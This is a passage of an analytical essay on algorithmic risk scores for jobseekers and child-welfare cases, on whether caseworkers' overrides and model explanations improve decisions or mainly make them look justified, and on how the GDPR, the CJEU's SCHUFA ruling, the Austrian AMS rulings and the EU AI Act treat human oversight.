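It also provides little evidence about corrections to the record. About 5% of the first reruns at a meeting changed the recommendation, but if the caseworker accepted the new recommendation, any benefit is credited to the system.

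Since April 2023, caseworkers have been able to override in any direction without a committee's approval. Rambjer is continuing the project with the economist Peter Fredriksson, but the October 2025 version appears to be the latest.

### Private information in Flanders and Germany

Other European studies are more favourable to caseworkers, although they address an easier question. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared three ways of choosing who gets job-search counselling in Flanders: by risk score, by the counsellor, and by jobseekers themselves. They found that counsellors appear to have valuable information about people's prospects that the score doesn't capture. The employment service used the score to assign only a small fraction of the people they studied.

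This supports the idea that caseworkers have something to add, but it doesn't show that their choices improve outcomes. Rambjer points out that the Flemish study doesn't address the missing outcomes. If two people have the same score and the one the counsellor picked takes longer to find work, the counsellor may have spotted a weaker candidate, or the counselling may have slowed that person's job search.

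*Predicting re-employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024) compares three predictions of whether the same people in Germany would find work within six months. Jobseekers gave a probability, their caseworkers said whether they expected it to happen, and a random forest made a prediction from administrative records. Jobseekers' assessments sometimes contained information that the model had missed, and so did caseworkers', though to a lesser extent. The caseworkers' yes-or-no answers carry less information than probabilities, so the comparison may understate what the caseworkers knew.

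The German result also suggests that much of a caseworker's private information starts with the jobseeker. Karin, for example, knows about her knee before her caseworker does. An agency can collect some of this information by asking jobseekers directly, as Denmark did when it built its decision tree around people's own confidence of finding work. Each such question improves the model and leaves the caseworker with less to add. The remaining information will tend to be too unusual for a form or too sensitive for someone to type into one.

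### Child-protection staff who disagreed with the score

The strongest evidence that people can improve on a risk score comes from the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of ending up in foster care. The score came without reasons, although staff knew what kinds of data went into it.

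The 21% fall in hospital admissions for injuries is uncertain on its own (*p* = 0.068), but a broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (*p* = 0.046). Staff achieved this without carrying out more investigations or investigating children with high scores more often than before. They made better choices about which children to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

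Disagreements with the model also became safer. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff had no access to the scores, and about 0.1 above when they did. The number of children was small and the difference is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.07), but it is consistent with staff having learned which high scores they could safely set aside.

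Grimon and Mills couldn't run a trial in which the model decided alone, because the law requires an investigation in some cases regardless of the score. Instead, they calculated how well the model might have done alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Staff who had the score did slightly better than the model did in this calculation, whatever realistic benefit an investigation was assumed to have, though the difference could be due to chance.

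The division of work suited people, because the model used a family's history but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes of the discussions suggest that teams paid more attention to who was in the household and what had changed recently when they could see a score. They may have considered how much an investigation would help, as well as the risk. Nearly a third of the children with the highest scores had already had an investigation in the past year, so another might have added little. The Swedish caseworkers' only comparable source of information was a conversation with someone they had never met and might not meet again.

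Newer studies show that staff don't always use scores in this way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The gain seems to have come from following the score more closely. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of staff discussions and found that staff disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

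### When the score is wrong because of a fault

From August 2016, staff answering the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a similar score from 1 to 20. A technical fault created an unplanned test by wrongly setting some inputs, such as counts of past contact with the authorities, to zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with scores recalculated later.

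Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the first group then received services, compared with 15% of the second.

Caseworkers were less good at catching scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and still investigated 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake, so they treated the false alarms with only some suspicion. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that they noticed overestimates.

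This doesn't prove that staff realised a score was wrong. They may have judged the call and the file for themselves and reached the decision that the correct score would have supported. But they weren't ignoring the scores entirely, because the share of cases meeting the mandatory standard that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the system's introduction. They could still see the missing history in the original records, which they had learned to read before the scores existed. New staff who have always worked with scores might do worse.

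The screen gave no reasons for the score. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault within days, since "no previous contact" would have looked odd next to a thick file. The researchers also say staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

### Overrides that tend to help

Overrides have the best record when the caseworker knows a specific fact about the case that the model lacks or has wrong. The Allegheny staff knew the missing history, the Colorado teams knew about the new allegation, and the Swedish caseworkers whose jobseekers had the best results knew about a job that was about to start. Dorota's missing degree and Maria's two years in the shoe shop are facts of this kind, and so is Yusuf's forklift certificate if a nearby employer is hiring forklift drivers.

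Overrides based on a general feeling about someone's prospects have a much poorer record. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to rely more on relevant private information and overreact less to highly salient events. A caseworker could also overreact to a striking detail, such as a jobseeker arriving late and badly dressed. Caseworkers in Portugal may have overreacted in this way to seeing a degree on a list of risk factors.

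Overrides meant to give help to those who would gain most from it are the hardest to judge. The aim is sensible, and the Colorado staff may have achieved it, but they had often seen the effects of the visits they were deciding about. An employment caseworker who sends Leif to a coach usually doesn't hear how it went. Neither a risk score nor its explanation indicates how coaching would affect him, so a caseworker who wants to choose on that basis needs evidence about what the programmes achieve.

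Even good private information can turn out to be wrong. In Sweden, caseworkers left some jobseekers to search alone because these jobseekers had some work or a job lined up, but about one in five of them was not in full-time work within six months. If Maria's caseworker denies her a training place because she expects a job in the spring, somebody should check then whether she got the job.

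## When explanations mainly make a decision look justified

An explanation may make a decision easier to accept even if it helps nobody correct the score. Legitimation means making a decision or system appear justified, whether or not it has become more correct or easier to correct. It can accompany real oversight or replace it, and people who are satisfied with the reasons they get can't easily tell which has happened.

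### Who has to accept what

Agencies need caseworkers to accept the tool, jobseekers to accept the decision, and courts and the public to accept the system as a whole. Caseworkers who don't accept the tool may ignore it, as many did in Switzerland.

The same explanation can affect each audience differently. Suppose the screen gives Yusuf's age and schooling as the reasons for putting him in group C. His caseworker may trust the tool more because they would have given the same reasons. Yusuf may feel insulted. A judge may only want to know that the agency gives reasons at all.

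These audiences also apply different standards. *The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) traces how people justified and criticised a Danish profiling tool between 2014 and 2022, and finds that they used five standards: accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy and discretion. A list of factors might help a caseworker use their discretion, but it is not evidence that the tool saves money or protects anyone's data.

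### Nobody has to be lying

An agency can make a decision look justified without deceit if it believes its own explanations. Sweden's managers, who didn't thoroughly understand their model, may well have believed theirs.

An organisation can also end up with a reassuring explanation just by listening to complaints. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. For half, the decision was sexist, because the model used gender and would have accepted the same applicant if they had been a man. For the other half, the model didn't use gender. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw the model's full points system, a chart of each input's share in the result (the kind SHAP produces), or a counterfactual. The table shows how many wrote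 a critical comment.

| Explanation | Sexist decision | Gender not used |
|---|---|---|
| Points system | 51% | 35% |
| Chart of input shares | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% |

Without an explanation, 55% criticised the sexist decision. According to the counterfactual, the bank would have agreed if the applicant had repaid within 12 months or had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000. It covered only things an applicant could change, so the wording was the same whether or not the model used gender. A bank that tested several explanations and kept the one that drew the least criticism would choose the counterfactual and unintentionally hide the sexism.

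The fall from 55% to 38% (*p* = 0.016) is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the only clear result among twelve comparisons. If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in six. But the main point doesn't depend on this result, since nobody could have learned about the sexism from that counterfactual.

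Explanations can also persuade people with relevant training to trust a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it for bail decisions. The model relied on race and gender, and only 9% of those who saw its actual rules said yes. Another group saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates, and 88% of them said yes. That explanation matched the model's decisions 98% of the time. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

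Lakkaraju and Bastani designed that explanation to mislead. SHAP is not designed to mislead, but it could have a similar effect because it can also rank sex or ethnicity low. Of six other students who could explore the model through several explanations, only one trusted it.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 Americans practised choosing the best age for a person to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice question, everyone saw the right answer. A third also got a useful reason, such as that people who expect to live long should claim later because their monthly payments will be higher. Another third got an empty reason, such as that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most benefits.

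In a test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had seen none. Yet the two groups that had seen explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, so an agency that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey could keep empty ones. But the researchers were surprised to find that empty explanations didn't make people any more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did.

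Other experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review suggest that an explanation's apparent source matters. In one, empty explanations increased trust when people believed a human had given them, but not when people believed a machine had. In another, they made decisions about removing online comments seem less biased if the moderator was human, but not if it was an AI. A much older study found that people accept poor excuses mainly for small inconveniences, so someone who has lost a training place may read the reasons more carefully.

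Professionals can like an explanation that doesn't help them decide. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident. The paper concludes that the explanations worked as reassurance rather than as evidence.

However, explanations don't reliably increase trust. Full explanations reduced it in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), perhaps because they were too long or complicated. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never raised the trust people reported, and nobody was fooled by a bad classifier. Participants were labelling the same items as the classifier, so they could see its mistakes, whereas a jobseeker or caseworker may have to wait a year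 to find out whether a prediction came true.

Experience with AI may also help. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often participants switched from their own answer to a wrong one that the AI suggested with a written explanation. Those without experience of AI switched 73% of the time, compared with 37% for those with experience. Many people who get letters from an employment service will also lack experience with AI.

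### Five signs of legitimation

It is hard to observe an agency's motives, but easier to observe how it produces and uses an explanation. Five signs suggest that an explanation mainly serves to make decisions look justified:

- The agency produces it before the caseworker has formed a judgement, or without one.
- The caseworker can't edit it.
- It names no fact that anyone could dispute.
- It leaves out the agency's own choices, such as thresholds.
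- Nobody tests whether it changes decisions.

The table applies these signs to Sweden's first letter, Austria's plan and the Portuguese experiment.

| | Sweden, letter to jobseekers | Austria, planned conversation | Portugal, list for caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced without the caseworker's judgement? | Yes | Yes, but the caseworker could add their own | Yes |
| Could the caseworker edit it? | No | Not the calculation, but they could record a different view | No, but they could replace the label |
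| Any fact to dispute? | No, only names of factors | Some, including the two strongest criteria | Yes, for some factors |
| Agency's own choices included? | No | Some | No |
| Tested for its effect on decisions? | No known test | No known test | Yes |

Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. Templates help an agency treat people consistently, and a good template can still include facts about the case, such as the hours someone has worked. An agency can even be right to stop caseworkers from editing the explanation of a score, because they would have to guess how the model reached it. But the caseworker is supposed to have made the decision, so they should be able to write the reasons for it.

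The most telling sign is that an agency hasn't tested whether its explanations help. Portugal's list had some of the same faults as Sweden's letter, but the employment service let researchers test whether the list helped. An agency that mainly wants acceptance has little to gain from such a test, because it may show that the explanations don't work.

### Sweden's "we"

The Swedish letter carried the agency's logo and the caseworker's signature. Its template included the sentence "Our assessment is that you will get the best help from a supervisor". *Too Far Away from the Job Market* points out that "we" seems to mean both the agency and the caseworker, and that the letter implies they used statistics to help reach a view. A reader would naturally assume that the caseworker had the final say and wrote the reasons.

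The software generated the reasons, and caseworkers could not change them. The model also had not assessed whether a supervisor would help. Caseworkers had more discretion with an earlier Swedish profiling tool. They were expected to consider its recommendation carefully but also use their professional judgement.

Suppose Dorota's caseworker thinks the refusal is wrong but doesn't expect the committee to grant an exception. If Dorota asks for the reasons in writing, she gets a letter signed by her caseworker that gives reasons the caseworker doesn't believe. Dorota has no way of knowing that her caseworker disagreed with the refusal.

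If the results of the experiments on human and machine sources also apply to letters, the word "we" may make thin reasons more persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested this on Swedish jobseekers. Berman analysed the letters' wording for the study but did not interview the people who received them.

His alternative letter separates the statistical tool's result from the caseworker's view. It ends with "I agree with this assessment", and the agency would use it only when the caseworker did agree. Caseworkers who disagreed would need a different letter, so managers could count how often staff had been signing decisions they thought were wrong.

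### What Austrian caseworkers were to say

In *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a four-page guide from December 2019, the Austrian agency AMS suggested answers to questions jobseekers might ask about the system. It told caseworkers to answer honestly and respectfully, avoid abbreviations, and focus the conversation on the person's opportunities, not on the group or the percentages.

If Maria asked to see her scores, the caseworker was to say "of course" and could give her a printout. The guide also listed the personal characteristics the model used. Caseworkers have a good reason not to dwell on a percentage with someone who has just lost their job, but the percentage affects what help Maria gets, and she might not know to ask about it.

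If she asked why the caseworker rated her chances that way, the suggested answer was that the rating came from a probability calculation, not the caseworker's personal assessment. The caseworker could then name the two criteria that had counted most. If she asked whether the group could change, the suggested answer was that the caseworker's assessment always counted for more than the computer's. Both answers could be true, but together they have the caseworker deny responsibility for the score while accepting it for the decision, which makes it hard to know whom to argue with.

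The guide also gave caseworkers a reply to the charge that the system discriminated against women, older people and people with disabilities. The reply was that the labour market partly discriminates, not the model, which only reflects people's chances. It mentioned older people and people with disabilities as examples but left out women. The model may well reflect real discrimination by employers, but the AMS chose to count caring responsibilities only for women and to spend less on people with low scores. Allhutter and colleagues argue that such a system is not neutral, because its design reflects social values and political goals.

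A jobseeker who asked whether the predictions were always right would be told that they were right about 80% of the time, and that caseworkers made the final decision anyway. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, see giving a single accuracy figure like this as a political gesture. The figure is certainly not very informative, since accuracy depends so much on the threshold. The point about the final decision is about caseworkers' discretion, not the accuracy of the predictions, and it would be reassuring only if caseworkers could find most of the mistakes.

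### Who takes the blame

Suppose a caseworker handles 500 jobseekers a year and the system is wrong about 100 of them. If the caseworker catches 20 of these mistakes, the agency's files will show the other 80 as the caseworker's own decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

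An explanation can make it easier to blame the caseworker. If Dorota's screen listed "education" as a factor, a manager might later ask why nobody questioned it, even though the word alone gave the caseworker no reason to. The agency would still have evidence that it had informed the caseworker.

Some caseworkers would be partly to blame, for example if Dorota had mentioned her degree and her caseworker had time to correct the record but didn't bother. The Austrian guide promised caseworkers real authority over the group, but no one knows whether managers would have held them responsible for the system's errors.

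### Acceptance before the tool arrives

Caseworkers may accept risk scores for reasons that have little to do with explanations. In *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2023) used interviews and written sources to study how profiling became acceptable inside France's employment service before frontline advisers used it. They trace this to technical and political changes in the tool, and to wider changes in how the service was organised and managed.

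They call the process "professional rationalization". They argue that it is powerful, and perhaps irreversible, even if it might sound gentler than imposing a tool through bureaucratic rules, because it changes advisers before the tool is in place.

An experiment like Portugal's would miss this kind of influence, because both groups of caseworkers would already have been through the same changes. Advisers who have learned to think about jobseekers in terms of risk may also find a list of risk factors convincing because it is familiar.

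Advisers may also have good reasons to accept a tool. In *The impact of digitalization on the autonomy of public service employees*, Chabanet and Noël Lemaitre (2025) found that some French advisers thought digital tools improved their work and gave them more room for manoeuvre. The study covers digital tools in general, so it is only indirect evidence about profiling.

### Why acceptance might be worth having

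Defenders of explanations can reply that acceptance is useful. A jobseeker who thinks a decision is fair may put more effort into the course that follows, and an accurate model doesn't help if caseworkers refuse to look at it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations considerably narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Acceptance is a benefit when the decision is right, but a jobseeker who accepts a wrong decision loses the chance to get it corrected.

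Reasons can also help jobseekers challenge a decision, even if caseworkers don't use them. This is probably the best reply, because jobseekers know more about their own lives than anyone else in the process. Dorota would immediately see that "no qualifications recorded" was wrong, whereas her caseworker might not know. But she could do little if the only reason given were "education". She also needs somewhere to take her objection, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that Polish jobseekers had no right of appeal.

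Another reply is that a system can deserve its legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes administrative legitimacy as the state's lasting claim to govern through rules and reasons. Accuracy is necessary for this but not enough. On this view, an agency that makes good decisions still owes people an explanation, and there is nothing suspicious about wanting them to accept it.

I agree that acceptance can be earned, but a rise in trust doesn't show that it has been.

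*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that much research treats explanations as a way to increase trust and neglects their use in spotting wrong predictions. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites older experiments in which people who knew why an automated system made mistakes trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Earned acceptance should depend on whether the decision is right. In the loan experiment, people who saw the chart of input shares rated the sexist decision as less fair than the one that ignored gender, while people who saw the counterfactual rated both the same. An employment service could run a similar test with invented cases, some containing a known error, to check whether its explanations make people less willing to accept wrong decisions. The test should include people with little education, because John-Mathews found that only people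 with higher education criticized the sexist decision clearly more than the other one.

Appeals offer another test. Suppose 100 jobseekers would appeal if the agency gave them no reasons, and 40 would win. The agency then tries two letters.

| | No reasons | Informative letter | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 38 | 24 |

Both letters reduce appeals by 40%, so an agency that counted only appeals would think them equally good. But the informative letter mostly deters people who would have lost, while the soothing one also deters 16 people who would have won. An informative letter might increase appeals if it alerts people to mistakes they would have missed. The comparison works only if whoever hears the appeals can recognise a wrong decision, which they may struggle to do if all they have is the same letter.

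## What the law requires of human oversight

European law mostly concerns whether a human has a real part in a decision, and rarely whether the human improves it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The AI Act, passed in 2024, covers oversight in more detail, but most of its duties for systems like jobseeker scoring don't apply yet.

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

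Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's work performance or economic situation. Nearly any risk score for jobseekers is therefore profiling.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Employment services will normally need such a law.

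Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if Maria's caseworker really decides which group she goes into. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated that organisations might add a human for show. Their joint guidelines of 2018 say that someone who routinely applies a machine's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. To count, a person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

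A caseworker's involvement can also remove some of the jobseeker's rights. Where Article 22 applies and an exception permits the automated decision, the jobseeker can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view, contest the result and demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If the caseworker's role takes the decision outside Article 22, the jobseeker loses these rights but can still see and correct their data. *When is a decision automated* argues that the law's definitions fit badly with systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

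The test also has little to do with the quality of the caseworker's judgement. A caseworker who overrides 130 recommendations at random has plenty of influence on the results, and so helps keep the agency outside Article 22. A caseworker who checks every file and rightly agrees each time is harder to distinguish from one who approves every recommendation without checking.

### When the score itself is the decision

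The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid on 7 December 2023, in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had only calculated a probability, but a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving the poor score. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

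Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had waited for the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling and quotes its reasoning at length in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). In the German case, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made. The Court of Justice also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), this settled a long argument among lawyers.

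The ruling doesn't specify how much a decision must depend on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Polish caseworkers at first changed 0.58% of profiles, which would clearly meet that test if they hadn't also chosen most of the answers used to produce the profiles. Sweden's 13.5% override rate is harder to classify. The test concerns the score's effect on the decision, and an override rate can't measure that.

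An employment service also differs from a bank because it usually produces the score and makes the decision itself. It can explain both, so the gap that concerned the Court of Justice is smaller. But if the ruling covered only scores produced by another organisation, an employment service could avoid it by building its own model.

### What the person is entitled to know

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in this position can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. It may be enough to say how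 far different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an Austrian court applying this approach to a credit agency. The court told the agency to explain how it had used a person's data, in a way that would help them challenge the decision.

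This is a demanding version of premise 1, that the explanation correctly reports what produced the recommendation. Sweden's first letter would probably have failed it, because it presented factors affecting the chance of getting a job as reasons for the decision. A letter explaining that two more years of recorded work would have put Maria in group A would do much better.

Under the court's suggestion, the agency could still choose which differences to mention. In the loan experiment described earlier, a true statement about what would have changed the result left out the model's use of gender. The right to an explanation also belongs to the jobseeker, not the caseworker, and applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers.

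### Austria's ban and the first two appeals

Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS's system on 16 August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day caseworkers were to start using it nationwide. The ban would lapse if the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected first that the law let the AMS process jobseekers' data but didn't mention creating new information about them by profiling. It also thought the system broke Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but said these guidelines didn't bind the AMS and nobody outside could enforce them, so some decisions might be based on the score alone.

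The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. The court read Article 22 as covering only decisions without any human involvement. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead caseworkers to routinely adopt the computer's value. The court replied that this concerned how well the AMS enforced its own rules, a separate question from whether the system was lawful. It therefore didn't examine whether caseworkers would have the time and inclination to disagree.

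The court victory came too late to be of much use. The ban also covered storing the data, so the AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system that autumn, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The AMS estimated that it had lost nearly all of its roughly €2.5 million investment.

The authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which set the judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. The AMS won on the first objection because its governing law described its task and the data it could use clearly enough to allow the processing, including of health data. But the court rejected the lower court's view of Article 22. It held that the score could still be an automated decision even though caseworkers made the final decision, because the bank had also made the final decision in SCHUFA.

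The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that guidelines and training courses might show that caseworkers wouldn't rely exclusively on the score. But that left open whether the score would still be the decisive influence on which group someone was put in. The lower court had made no findings on what else caseworkers would consider, how much weight they would give it, or how they would use the score.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the AMS's governing law that would authorise an automated decision, so if the score was decisive, the AMS would need another legal basis. Nobody had yet looked for one. The court sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court with instructions to hold a hearing.

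### The 2025 ruling and its evidence

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban again on 1 September 2025, in decision W256 2235360-1/36E. It found that caseworkers' part in the process was substantive, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that reported the ruling in detail. Several safeguards persuaded it:

- Caseworkers had training in judging people's prospects for themselves, including things the model lacked, such as motivation, debt and housing.
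- A personal interview came before every assessment.
- Caseworkers could correct the computer's value, and the computer couldn't later overwrite the correction.
- They could read a more detailed explanation of the result, and ask a specialist in their regional office to check it if they had doubts.
- Managers could monitor corrections and step in if someone routinely accepted the computer's value.

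Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound also says the ruling supports continued use of the tool, but the tool was no longer in use. The head of the AMS said the agency would not revive it, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

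The safeguards are better than just stating that a human decides. The specialist and the protection against overwriting address obstacles to overriding a score. But nearly everything on the list describes what the AMS told or allowed caseworkers to do. The system never ran nationwide. A pilot had been running since late 2018, but PPC Land's account gives no figures for how often caseworkers in it changed a value or how often they were right to.

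The court said there were no indications that caseworkers would disregard their instructions and treat the score as decisive, but this is weak evidence because few people had used the system. Polish caseworkers could also change any profile but rarely did. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendations, and the court responded by citing the AMS's measures to prevent this. Those measures may have worked, but nobody had tried them at scale. The account also doesn't mention the AMS's performance targets, which would not have reflected caseworkers' changes.

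In the court's defence, it had to judge a plan, because the authority had banned the system before its launch. The best evidence, which would have come from caseworkers using the system, could not exist, and it would be harsh to forbid an agency's system because nobody had used it yet. But the GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they follow its principles. If a court looks for signs that caseworkers defer to the scores, and finds none because the system hardly ran, it comes close to reversing that burden of proof.

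Records from a pilot might have helped show whether caseworkers simply follow the score. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers have short-term scores just below the 66% threshold and another 1,000 just above it. Their prospects are almost the same, so caseworkers who judge for themselves should put similar numbers of each in group A.

| Put in group A, per 1,000 | Just below 66% | Just above 66% | Difference |
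|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation mostly decides | 60 | 930 | 870 |
| The caseworker mostly decides | 400 | 450 | 50 |

In the first row, the recommendation changed the result for at least 870 people in every 1,000. In the second it may have changed only about 50. Rambjer's records of Swedish caseworkers looked more like the second row, despite rules that made some overrides very difficult. Austria had generous rules and no such records. (The comparison would miss caseworkers who react to the percentage and not the group, so it couldn't clear a system completely.)

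The court also counted the detailed explanations in the AMS's favour. According to PPC Land, caseworkers' access to them helped distinguish the AMS from the bank in SCHUFA. The explanations therefore helped establish human control in law, although the court made no finding that they helped caseworkers notice a wrong score.

### Is jobseeker scoring "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The annex's entry on public services fits caseworkers' risk scores better than its entry on employment, which covers recruiting people and managing workers. The public services entry includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's preamble mentions social services that protect people who lose their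 jobs.

A tool like Sweden's, which recommends who may join a support programme, is therefore probably high-risk. An agency could object that job-search coaching isn't an essential service, or that its tool only ranks people and doesn't judge eligibility. Either objection would be weak where a low score keeps someone out of training.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so the agency couldn't avoid that classification by pointing to the caseworker. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that this exemption isn't available for profiling. The AI Act therefore avoids the oddity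 of Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a caseworker's involvement can remove the protection.

However, the Act applies only to AI. Its preamble excludes systems that follow rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover the Polish profiles or the Catalan points system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also cast doubt on whether some uses of logistic regression, the method Austria chose, count as AI. An agency that uses a simple, readable model might therefore escape duties it would face if it used a neural network.

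### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. An employment service that builds its own model is both.

Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. They must build each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also explicitly covers automation bias, requiring that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

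Caseworkers can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. An agency that put a warning about it on every screen could fairly claim to have met this part of Article 14, even if its caseworkers kept accepting wrong scores.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Five-minute interviews like Poland's would be hard to reconcile with "necessary support", but the article sets no time requirement. It also leaves open whether people have the necessary authority if using it means applying to a committee that nearly always refuses.

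Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a caseworker made the decision, so it covers much of what Article 22 leaves out. The "main elements of the decision" could well include the agency's thresholds, which Sweden's letter omitted. But the article gives no right to a new decision, and no court seems to have said how closely the explanation must match the model's calculation.

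### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 or 86.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies, unchanged since 2018 |
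| AI Act, Article 4 (staff knowledge of AI) | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 for new systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026 |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists this among the duties that authorities can now enforce. It is the only duty in the Act that currently gives much help to caseworkers who have to judge risk scores.

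Agencies have more time to bring existing systems into compliance. If an agency puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employment service that launches a model on 1 December 2027 could therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches it two days later. Sweden's 2023 model could run until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, unless the agency significantly redesigns it.

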